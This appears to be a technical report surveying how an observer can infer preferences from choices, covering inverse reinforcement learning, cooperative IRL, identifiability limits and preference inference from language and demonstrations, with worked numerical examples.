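An object's position can strongly affect whether it is chosen. In Franke and Degen's experiment, the odds that a participant chose the intended figure were about 3.6 times as high when it was in the middle as when it was on the left, and about twice as high when it was on the right as on the left. Participants in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* rated all three objects with sliders and showed no clear effect of position. Ratings may therefore be less vulnerable than single choices, though the two experiments also differed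 in other ways. Language models can also show order effects. The usual remedy is to randomize the order of the objects every time.

Random order doesn't help if the cloud is eye-catching wherever it is. To measure this kind of salience, researchers give listeners a message they can't understand and record which object they guess. According to Duff and colleagues, Sikos and others found that with this measurement, a model of a purely literal listener predicted people's choices about as well as the full RSA model. But the measurement is less useful for studying preferences, because a listener who likes clouds may also pick the cloud when the message makes no sense. The observer can instead ask which object the partner would like to get rid of. An object that merely stands out may attract the partner's attention under both instructions, but the partner should pick an object they like only under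 the original instruction.

Habit is hard to separate from preference because it often begins with a preference and outlasts it. Suppose the partner has always cut the loaf thin, and the observer swaps the knife for a slicing machine set to thick. The partner has a reason to turn the dial if it likes thin toast, but may leave it alone if it was only following a routine. The dial has to be easy to find and turn, or the partner might keep the thick setting just to avoid the effort. The observer can also create a habit by accident. Saying "Perfect!" whenever the partner takes the cloud teaches it to take clouds, so the observer should respond to every choice in the same way.

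### Changing one cause at a time

The simplest procedure removes some causes at the start and then varies the others separately:

1. Put the permitted objects in plain view, point them out, and place them equally far from the partner. Shuffle their positions before each trial. This deals with unseen options, effort and position.
2. Give the same instruction about 20 times, with other tasks in between, and record how often the partner takes the cloud. This is the baseline.
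3. Add that any red object will do, and repeat the trials. If the rate changes, the partner may have been looking for a hidden meaning in the original wording.
4. Go back to the original wording and use two speakers with opposite known tastes. A gap between their rates is a sign of deference, and the average of the rates shows which way the partner itself leans.
5. Go back to one speaker and ask the partner to choose a day ahead. A different choice suggests temptation or a change of mind.
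6. Go back to immediate choices and change the routine, for example by using a new room or a new way of picking up the objects. A preference should survive the move better than a habit.

The observer returns to the baseline between changes so that each difference has only one likely source. Repeating the baseline at the end also helps, because the partner may have grown bored with clouds.

Twenty trials are enough to detect only large effects. The earlier rates of 85 and 45 percent differ by 40 points, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference if each speaker has 20 independent choices. With five choices each, the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance.

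Some changes affect two causes at once. "Any red object will do" clarifies the words, but the partner also learns from it that the observer doesn't mind which object they get, so the partner has less reason to defer. If the partner's choices change in step 3, the observer needs the result of step 4 to tell the two explanations apart, because step 4 keeps the wording fixed.

Few observers outside a laboratory will have time for all six steps, or a partner patient enough to complete them. If the partner is trying to be helpful, the comparison between two speakers is the most valuable step, because deference is likely and rearranging the table can't remove it. An observer who can't run even that test should assign a probability to deference, as in the worked example, and accept a weaker conclusion.

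## How this relates to inverse reinforcement learning

Most errands involve more than one choice. A partner fetching a drink has to decide where to look as well as what to pour, and the first decision matters mainly because of what it makes possible later. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the reasoning used so far to whole sequences of choices. IRL researchers have also worked out which facts about a preference no amount of observation can reveal, and many of these limits also apply when an agent fills a single gap in an instruction.

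### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives a number for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps away by *γ<sup>t</sup>*, so later rewards count for less. A policy *π*(*a* | *s*) gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

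In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 definition of inverse reinforcement learning: given measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, determine the reward function that the actor is optimising.

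Early methods assumed that the actor made no mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assumed instead that the actor chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value:

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

*Q<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a policy of this kind Boltzmann-rational. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions and applies Bayes' rule:

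$$P(R \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n, a_n) \propto P(R)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A partner who fills a single gap takes one action in one state. No further actions follow, so *Q<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the utility of option *a*. The instruction limits the actions to the permitted options *O(u)*, and the policy becomes the noisy choice rule. Inferring a preference for clouds from a response to "red" is therefore IRL with one state and two actions.

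### An errand with two steps

Suppose the observer says "Bring me something to drink". The kitchen next door has tea and water, and the pantry across the garden has juice and water. The partner chooses a room and then a drink, and the instruction permits all four combinations.

Suppose also that the partner gains 2 units from bringing its favourite drink and 0 from bringing any other. The walk through the garden is worth 1 unit to a partner who enjoys it and −1 to one who doesn't. Three possible favourites and two attitudes to the walk make six hypotheses, and the observer gives each a probability of 1/6. To keep the arithmetic simple, *β* is 1 and there is no discounting.

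For a partner who prefers juice and dislikes the walk, the pantry is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the kitchen is worth 0. This partner goes to the pantry with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73. A partner who prefers tea and dislikes the walk goes there with probability 0.05. In the pantry, a partner who prefers juice takes it 88 percent of the time, while one who prefers tea takes juice half the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps and applying Bayes' rule gives these results:

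| What the observer sees | Prefers tea | Prefers water | Prefers juice | Enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sets off for the pantry | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Juice from the pantry | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Water from the pantry | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Water from the kitchen | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The route makes the choice of drink more informative. If the observer saw only that the partner took juice over water in the pantry, the probability that the partner prefers juice would be 0.59, and the probability for tea would still be 1/3. Because the partner could have gone to the kitchen for tea but didn't, the probability for juice rises to 0.84.

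Knowing which drink the partner brought also helps an observer explain its route. If the partner brings water from the pantry when the same water was available next door, it probably likes the garden. An observer who sees only the water arrive learns nothing about whether the partner likes the garden, because the evidence from the two possible routes cancels out.

These figures assume that the partner knows what is in each room and goes by its own taste. The second assumption is doubtful when the drink is for someone else. If the partner defers to the observer, the drink columns reflect which drink it thinks the observer wants. The walk column is less affected, because the observer has little reason to care which way the partner goes. In a longer errand, the details that don't matter to the person asking may therefore be the best evidence of the partner's own preferences.

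### What counts as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that researchers can treat many kinds of human behaviour in the same way. In their setting a robot watches a person, and the reward function applies to trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. To interpret something the person did, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and which trajectories each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to trajectories the grounding. If *C* is the set of options and *ψ(c)* is the grounding of option *c*, then

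$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

This is the same noisy choice rule, where an option's utility is the average reward of the trajectories it represents. The table lists some of their cases, then adds filling a gap in an instruction, which fits the same scheme.

| Behaviour | Set of options | What each option stands for |
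|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two on show | Itself |
| Demonstrating a task | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| Praising or criticising | Praise, or criticism | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | The trajectories that fit it, all equally likely |
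| Filling a gap | Every action that satisfies the instruction | Itself |

The off switch shows why the grounding matters. Pressing a button has no reward of its own, so the robot treats it as standing for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is. The robot can then compare this with the trajectory it was about to follow and conclude that the person preferred stopping.

An agent's choice of how to fill a gap in an instruction falls between a comparison and a demonstration as evidence of its preferences. Nobody shows the agent a list of options, as in a comparison, but the instruction narrows the options much more than a bare request for a demonstration would. Because the options are never listed, the observer can be wrong about which ones the agent was choosing from, with the consequences that Freedman and colleagues measured.

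The instruction is also a choice from everything the observer could have said. Jeon and colleagues point out that this case is equivalent to the RSA model. Their example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moved would satisfy it, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. A single exchange therefore provides evidence of the observer's preferences through the instruction and of the partner's through the response.

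Instead of choosing an object, the partner may also be able to ask "Which one?" or refuse. Jeon and colleagues use the term "meta-choice" for a person's choice between kinds of feedback, such as correcting a robot or switching it off, and argue that this choice is informative too. By the same reasoning, if the partner takes the cloud when it could have asked, this may mean that it has a clear preference, or that it thinks the observer doesn't mind.

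The formula also makes it easy to combine evidence. If the observations are independent given the reward function, the observer multiplies their probabilities, using a separate *β* for each kind of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot request whichever kind of feedback had the highest expected information gain. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. The earlier example of three red shapes followed a similar pattern, with the broadest instruction first and a narrower one second.

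### A partner who knows it is teaching

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this is a poor assumption when the observer is a robot meant to help. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it less than someone who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is. The robot also shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers as its own, because it would then want coffee for itself.

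Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter *θ* that only the human knows. In this report's terms, the human is the partner whose preference is in question, and the robot is the observer. Neither has a separate goal of teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both.

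Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, and the robot initially treats every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to ignore it concludes that *θ* is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

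When both players allow for this, the human makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the total from a mixed pair, 1 + 50, equals the total from making only staples, 92(1 − *θ*). An observer who assumed that she wasn't teaching would conclude from the mixed pair that *θ* is exactly 0.5.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulations of a robot moving around a grid. They used 500 random reward functions in each condition, with either three or ten features. A demonstrator who only wanted reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. In the researchers' example, a demonstrator who chose a path to teach the robot visited both good areas. The robot did better on every measure after teaching demonstrations, including how much reward it lost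 by not knowing the true reward function.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human in this game with a noisy one. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she weighs how each action will change the robot's beliefs. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it expects her to do so. The probability of an action by the human is

$$P(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\,b_R,\,a_H,\,a_R;\,\theta)}$$

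where *a<sub>H</sub>* and *a<sub>R</sub>* are the actions of the human and the robot. The important difference from ordinary IRL is *b<sub>R</sub>*, the robot's current belief about *θ*. The value of an action now depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and what the robot should conclude depends on how the human values her actions. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she is making salad, and she does nothing for a turn. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe can't learn from her inaction. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so she must want soup.

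The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes and the robot started with no information about which one she wanted.

| How consistently the human acts | Human ignores the robot's beliefs, standard IRL | Human teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| *β* = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| *β* = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

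Teaching helps little when the human is very erratic, but helps a lot otherwise. The two columns differ in the behaviour of both the human and the robot, so they don't show how much each change contributes. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the robot expected, and a real cook might not.

Even two players who want to cooperate may not understand each other. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to make a robot pick up a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is to press the button that matches the object, but the opposite would work just as well if both expected it. The observer therefore has to know both that its partner is teaching and which convention the partner is using.

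A partner who doesn't know about the observer has no reason to teach. If the cook had only stopped to answer the phone, the pragmatic robot would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the pause. Similarly, if *θ* is 0.49 and the person with the office supplies doesn't know the robot is learning, she makes two staples, and a robot that expects teaching wrongly concludes that *θ* is below 0.45. The opposite mistake, taking a lesson for an ordinary choice, led to the false conclusion that *θ* was exactly 0.5.

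When a partner fills a gap in its instructions, an observer needs to know whether the partner expects that choice to guide many later ones. If so, the partner may choose something typical of what it likes, even if another option would please it more today. Otherwise, it will probably just take what it wants now. A choice meant to teach can convey more about the partner's preferences, but one made without that aim is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on what the partner thinks the observer will conclude.

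### What behaviour leaves open

A preference is identifiable if an observer with enough evidence could distinguish it from every alternative. Skalse and colleagues studied what an observer could learn from unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. They found that two kinds of change to the reward function leave a Boltzmann-rational policy the same, so the observer could not detect them.

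One is potential shaping, which gives the agent a reward for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Φ* can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero in states where the task is over. The drink errand already has this problem. A partner who enjoys the garden behaves the same way as one who dislikes it but finds anything from the pantry 2 units better, perhaps because the pantry is cold. The better drinks exactly make up for the less pleasant walk. The observer's figure of 0.72 for enjoying the walk depended on leaving cold drinks out of the hypotheses.

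The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′*-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average. Suppose a machine has one button for water and another that gives tea or juice with equal probability. A partner who values tea and juice at 2 units each will press the second button as often as one who values tea at 4 and juice at 0. If the machine later has separate buttons for tea and juice, the second partner will prefer the tea button and the first will have no preference between them.

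Neither change does any harm while the machine stays the same, because the rival reward functions rank all policies in the same order and the observer can use any of them to choose well for the partner. But the choice between them can matter in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects there, the inferred reward function may be almost unconstrained. This result applies only when rewards depend on the state an action leads to, as they do when a machine dispenses drinks at random.

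A partner that always takes the best option reveals less about its preferences than a noisy one. If it takes water every time it has a free choice, the observer never learns whether it prefers tea to juice. A noisy partner sometimes takes tea or juice instead, and how often it takes each shows how much it likes them. But this works only if the observer knows the form of the noise.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the observer's model of the agent is wrong. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong *β* will still rank all policies correctly, given enough data, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who only wants to know which policies are best can get more of the model wrong, as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones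 most often.

Mistakes about the discount rate or the effects of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that even a tiny mistake of either kind rules out any guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, a distance they describe as very large. This is a worst-case result, so a tiny mistake may often do little damage. They also prove that a small change in observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards, but they concede a similar limitation, since the proof relies on agents who are close to indifferent about everything.

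### Preferences and irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy *p(R)* and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

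Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is impossible without assumptions about its planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

A small example shows what an observer can and cannot learn by varying the instruction. Suppose the partner has a strict ranking of clouds, circles and squares, and always takes either the permitted shape it likes best or the one it likes least. The observer gives three instructions, each allowing two shapes.

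| What the partner has done so far | Rankings left if it takes the best | Rankings left if it takes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Took a cloud over a circle | 3 | 3 |
| Then took a circle over a square | 1 | 1 |
| Then took a cloud over a square | 1 | 1 |

The second instruction helps by reducing the number of explanations from six to two. But those two have opposite rankings, and no further instruction can separate them because they always predict the same response. If all twelve explanations start out equally likely, the observer begins with 3.58 bits of uncertainty and can never get below 1 bit.

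The noisy choice rule avoids this problem only by assumption. Multiplying both *β* and every utility by −1 leaves *βU* unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. An observer who requires *β* to be zero or greater is assuming that the partner doesn't systematically choose what it likes least. This is sensible, but the observer doesn't learn it from the partner's choices.

The obvious reply is that a partner who always takes what it hates is a needlessly complicated idea, so the observer should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

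1. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a complete but useless explanation. For example, the person may want nothing and act by fixed rules, or may want only to do exactly what they do.
3. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
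4. A realistic explanation has to include more than the behaviour, such as how far each bias pulls the person away from what they want in each situation. It is therefore longer.

Negating the reward function and adjusting the planner to match also takes very little code, so the realistic explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the useless and reversed explanations, provided that the programming language is reasonable. They conjecture the fourth step and argue for it informally. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full explanation of a person would have to include the strength of this effect for each product, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the observer still can't use simplicity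 to determine whether the partner loves clouds or hates them.

The problem also arises in less artificial cases. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites here, but each leads her to call.

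### Replies

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the inference is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a reasonable way to pursue one. One such assumption is that people tend to choose what they like. It rules out the reversed ranking in the table but doesn't distinguish someone who enjoys smoking from someone who can't stop, so the observer will usually need more specific assumptions too.

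Researchers can add known human errors to the model, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs and temptation. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and a more accurate model reduced them. This suggests that a more accurate model helps even if it is imperfect, although the proofs about discount rates show that it is not guaranteed to.

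An observer could also use data to learn how the partner errs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an obstacle to learning the errors and the preferences together from one stream of behaviour. Learning them separately is more promising, for instance by first watching the partner on tasks where its goal is already known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the two in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that the partner makes the same kinds of mistake on tasks where its goal is known as on tasks where it isn't.

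Another approach is to look at how the partner reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is high. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, provided the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that. Observers can't read a person's brain this way, but they can change the situation. If Alice knew Bob's cards, her next decision would be much more revealing. Even then, the observer would have to assume that she was trying to get what she wanted.

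Changing the situation also helps with the ambiguities Skalse and colleagues describe. They suggest combining behaviour from several environments, because each one rules out different reward functions. In the errand for a drink, the observer could move a cold bottle of water from the pantry to the kitchen and put it beside a warm one. A partner who went to the pantry for cold drinks will now tend to take the cold bottle and stay indoors, while one who went for the walk will still cross the garden. A new instruction has the same effect when it allows a combination the partner has never been able to choose.

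How much of this work the observer needs to do depends on how it will use the answer. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, an observer who only wants to predict which shape the partner will take next doesn't need to know whether the partner is taking its favourite or its least favourite, because the prediction is the same either way. The difference matters if the observer wants to give the partner a present, because the right choice would be a cloud under one explanation and a square under the other.

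## Learning a person's values from vague requests and other indirect signals

A household robot or a booking assistant can learn about the person it works for without a questionnaire, both from how the person words a request and from what they do when a task leaves room to choose. With a request, the machine has to fill in the missing details itself rather than watch the person fill them in, so it learns from what the person chose to mention.

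### How a person words a request

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach with the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The flight is expensive, so the choice alone suggests that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. But they named the airline when they could have said "the expensive flight", so the airline probably matters to them, and they may still prefer to pay less. Earlier systems worked out which action the words referred to and inferred the reward from that action alone, so they missed the evidence in the wording.

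The model of Lin and colleagues gives each utterance a probability with two parts:

$$P(u \mid \theta, F) = w\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, F) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

*F* is the set of available flights, and *θ* is a list of weights for how much the person likes or dislikes each feature of a flight. *P*<sub>action</sub> is high for words that would lead a listener to the person's favourite flight in *F*. *P*<sub>reward</sub> is high for words that describe the person's tastes, regardless of which flights are available. The weight *w*, from 0 to 1, is the person's "nearsightedness", or how much they care about this booking rather than later ones. The machine uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about *θ* after each request.

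Suppose a traveller can choose between a nonstop JetBlue flight and a Delta flight with one stop. The machine assigns equal probability to the traveller caring only about flying JetBlue and caring only about avoiding stops. Either way, the traveller wants the first flight, and "JetBlue" and "nonstop" identify it equally well, so someone thinking only about this booking uses each word half the time. Suppose someone describing their tastes names the feature they care about 90 percent of the time. If *w*, the weight on the current booking, is 0.5, a traveller who cares about the airline says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and one who cares about stops says it with probability 0.3. Hearing "JetBlue" therefore raises the probability that the traveller cares about the airline from 0.5 to 0.7. If *w* were 1, that probability would stay at 0.5.

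To test the model, the researchers paired Mechanical Turk workers in a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received randomly chosen weights for eight features, such as price and number of stops. Both players saw three flights, and the user described the best one in their own words. In each later round, with three new flights, the other player could guess which one the user wanted or ask for another description. Correct guesses earned both players points, and guesses made without another description earned more, so users had a reason to give descriptions that would help in later rounds. Some did ("anything but american"), while others just gave the price of the flight they wanted.

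The researchers then gave the model the users' requests from 91 of the 813 games. They tested its estimate of the weights on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where a random pick would be right a third of the time.

| What the model used | Picked the best flight |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words referred to | 52.8% |
| Only how the words described the user's tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

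For comparison, a model that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would score 60.2 percent.

Most of the benefit came from the descriptions, especially when the model had seen few requests. The choice of flight became more useful over time, because users kept mentioning the same strong likes and dislikes, while each new choice gave information about all eight features. With five or more requests, the combined model did significantly better than the model that used only descriptions.

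The part of the model that worked out which flight a request referred to was right only 74 percent of the time, and each mistake fed a false choice into the inference. The researchers also fixed *w* at 0.5. Relying on the better of the two clues for each request would have given an accuracy of 62.9 percent, but in practice it is hard to know which clue to trust. Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention the airline only to identify the flight.

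Real travellers may also reveal less than these users did. The 91 games were the highest-scoring ones, in which the players had communicated best. The users had been told what to like and earned points for conveying it, so they were more like deliberate teachers than people in a hurry to book a flight.

Later work has replaced the fixed list of features with open-ended descriptions. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, tell a language model to role-play as a person with each candidate goal and measure the probability it assigns to the user's actual words. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The system can detect that its list of goals is incomplete because the list includes an "unspecified" goal. If that goal explains the user's words best, the system proposes new ones.

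The evidence for this method is mixed. In a simulated grocery shop with ten user profiles, people rated its baskets significantly higher than those from a version that kept a list of goals without the probability calculation, but not significantly higher than those from a version that kept no goals and planned directly from the conversation. A language model played the shoppers, so the method still needs to be tested with real ones.

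### What a person does when a task leaves room

"Prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash the apple, whether to cut it, and where to put it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, look for the answers in what the person has done before. Their system receives three demonstrations, either as video from the person's viewpoint or as written lists of actions. The demonstrations have no labels and may reflect several preferences, so the system has to work out which one matters for the new instruction. It does this in two steps:

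$$\hat S = \arg\max_S P(S \mid D, I, E)$$

$$\hat A = \arg\max_A P(A \mid I, \hat S, E)$$

*D* is the set of demonstrations, *I* the instruction and *E* the current scene. "Arg max" means the option with the highest probability. The system first picks the most probable preference, *Ŝ*, and states it in words, such as "wash fruit before eating". It then picks the most probable plan, *Â*, given that statement.

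In one example, a person puts oranges, apples, a banana and a strawberry on a bed, a DVD on a table and a club sandwich on a countertop. The DVD and the sandwich rule out the simpler explanations that everything goes on the bed or that all food does. In a new scene with a grape, a pencil and a banana, Llama 3, an older model, put all three on the bed, while GPT-4.1 put only the fruit there. Common sense doesn't predict this preference, so the system has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

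The researchers built a benchmark of 290 such preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. Their main experiments cover preferences about where things go and how to handle them, and about the order in which to do tasks. These experiments leave out finer details, such as whether to wash or cut the apple in their opening example. The table shows how often two of the models named the right preference.

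| Model and input | Placement, with demonstrations | Placement, without | Order, with demonstrations | Order, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written actions | 92.5% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 92.5 percent, but this is weaker evidence of learning from behaviour than it seems, because the model scored 82.0 percent without seeing anything the person had done. Xu and colleagues explain that common sense provides a default for where things belong. The prompt also lists every possible preference, so the model only has to choose one that suits the scene, whereas a real household has no such list. The results for order are more convincing because the demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by nearly 60 points.

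The researchers also counted how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each plan into the ideal one. The ideal plans averaged about 16 actions for placement and 36 for order. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| How the model got the preference | Errors, placement | Errors, order |
|---|---|---|
| Planned straight from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Stated the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 |
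| Received the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring the preference, not planning. This is right for placement, where a model that knows the preference makes almost no errors. It is less convincing for order, where a model given the correct preference still makes most of the errors it makes after stating a preference itself.

The benefit of stating the preference is also uncertain. The prompt for that step lists the candidate preferences, but the prompt for planning straight from the demonstrations doesn't, so the list may have helped. When the researchers told Gemini to infer the preference without writing it down, its placement errors fell from 8.72 to 4.56. Writing the preference down reduced them only a little further, to 4.28, but made a larger difference for order.

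Models that worked from video often missed brief but important actions. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing. It also had trouble applying a preference in a new room. Its accuracy on order was 68.2 percent when the demonstrations and the test used the same room, and 52.1 percent when they didn't. GPT-5.5, which received the actions as text, fell only from 86.9 to 78.0 percent.

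Newer models may do better, but the people in the benchmark are simulated agents whose actions come from a rule-based planner. A real person is less predictable and may wash an apple on Monday and forget on Tuesday. Such inconsistent evidence makes it risky to commit to the most probable preference, as the two-step formula does. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.55 to the person liking apples peeled and 0.45 to their liking the skin on. Under the formula, it would peel the apple. But if an unwanted peeling is five times as bad as an unwanted skin, which the person can still remove, the machine should leave the skin on, because the expected loss is 0.55, compared with 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 for peeling.

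### Combining words, actions and traces

A machine can infer a person's goals better by using their words and actions together. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied this with a puzzle in which a person and a robot collect keys and open doors to reach one of four gems. In one example, the person first asks the robot to unlock the blue door. They could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a different door, so they probably want the yellow or blue gem.

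Before anyone had moved, observers who read the instructions gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.51, while those who saw no instructions gave it 0.23, about the same as guessing. By the end, the two groups had reached 0.94 and 0.92. The instructions therefore mostly helped observers reach the answer sooner, which matters to an assistant that has to start helping before the person has finished.

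*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) made the assistant itself the observer. In similar puzzles, the system gave the correct goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. It tracked every possible goal and chose the action with the lowest expected cost, as in the apple example. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems they might want.

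The assistant has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that it might otherwise conclude, from having stood still so far, that the person wants something that requires no help.

A machine can learn about the preferences of people it has never watched, because their surroundings reflect what they have done. Rohin Shah and others developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Suppose a robot arrives in a family's home and finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy hallway. If each careless walk through the hallway has a 10 percent chance of breaking the vase and each careful walk has a 1 percent chance, the vase survives 20 walks with probability 0.12 if the family is careless and 0.82 if it is careful. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two cases should now give a probability of 0.87 that the family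 is careful with the vase. If the family had walked past only once, that probability would be 0.52.

This kind of evidence needs no effort from the family, but the robot has to make assumptions about the past. The vase may be a replacement, or someone may have put it there an hour ago. Some things stay where they are because nobody cares about them, so an untouched box in the corner doesn't show that the family wants it there.

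### From a preference to a value

These methods recover what someone wants in a particular kind of situation, but a value is broader. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines values as desirable goals that specify which states of the world are preferable, and by how much. In its notation, a person has a separate preference between two states for each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A traveller's preference for a nonstop flight over one with a layover might be 0.8 for saving time and −0.5 for saving money. If the traveller books the nonstop flight, the observer learns that they preferred it overall, but not the separate scores.

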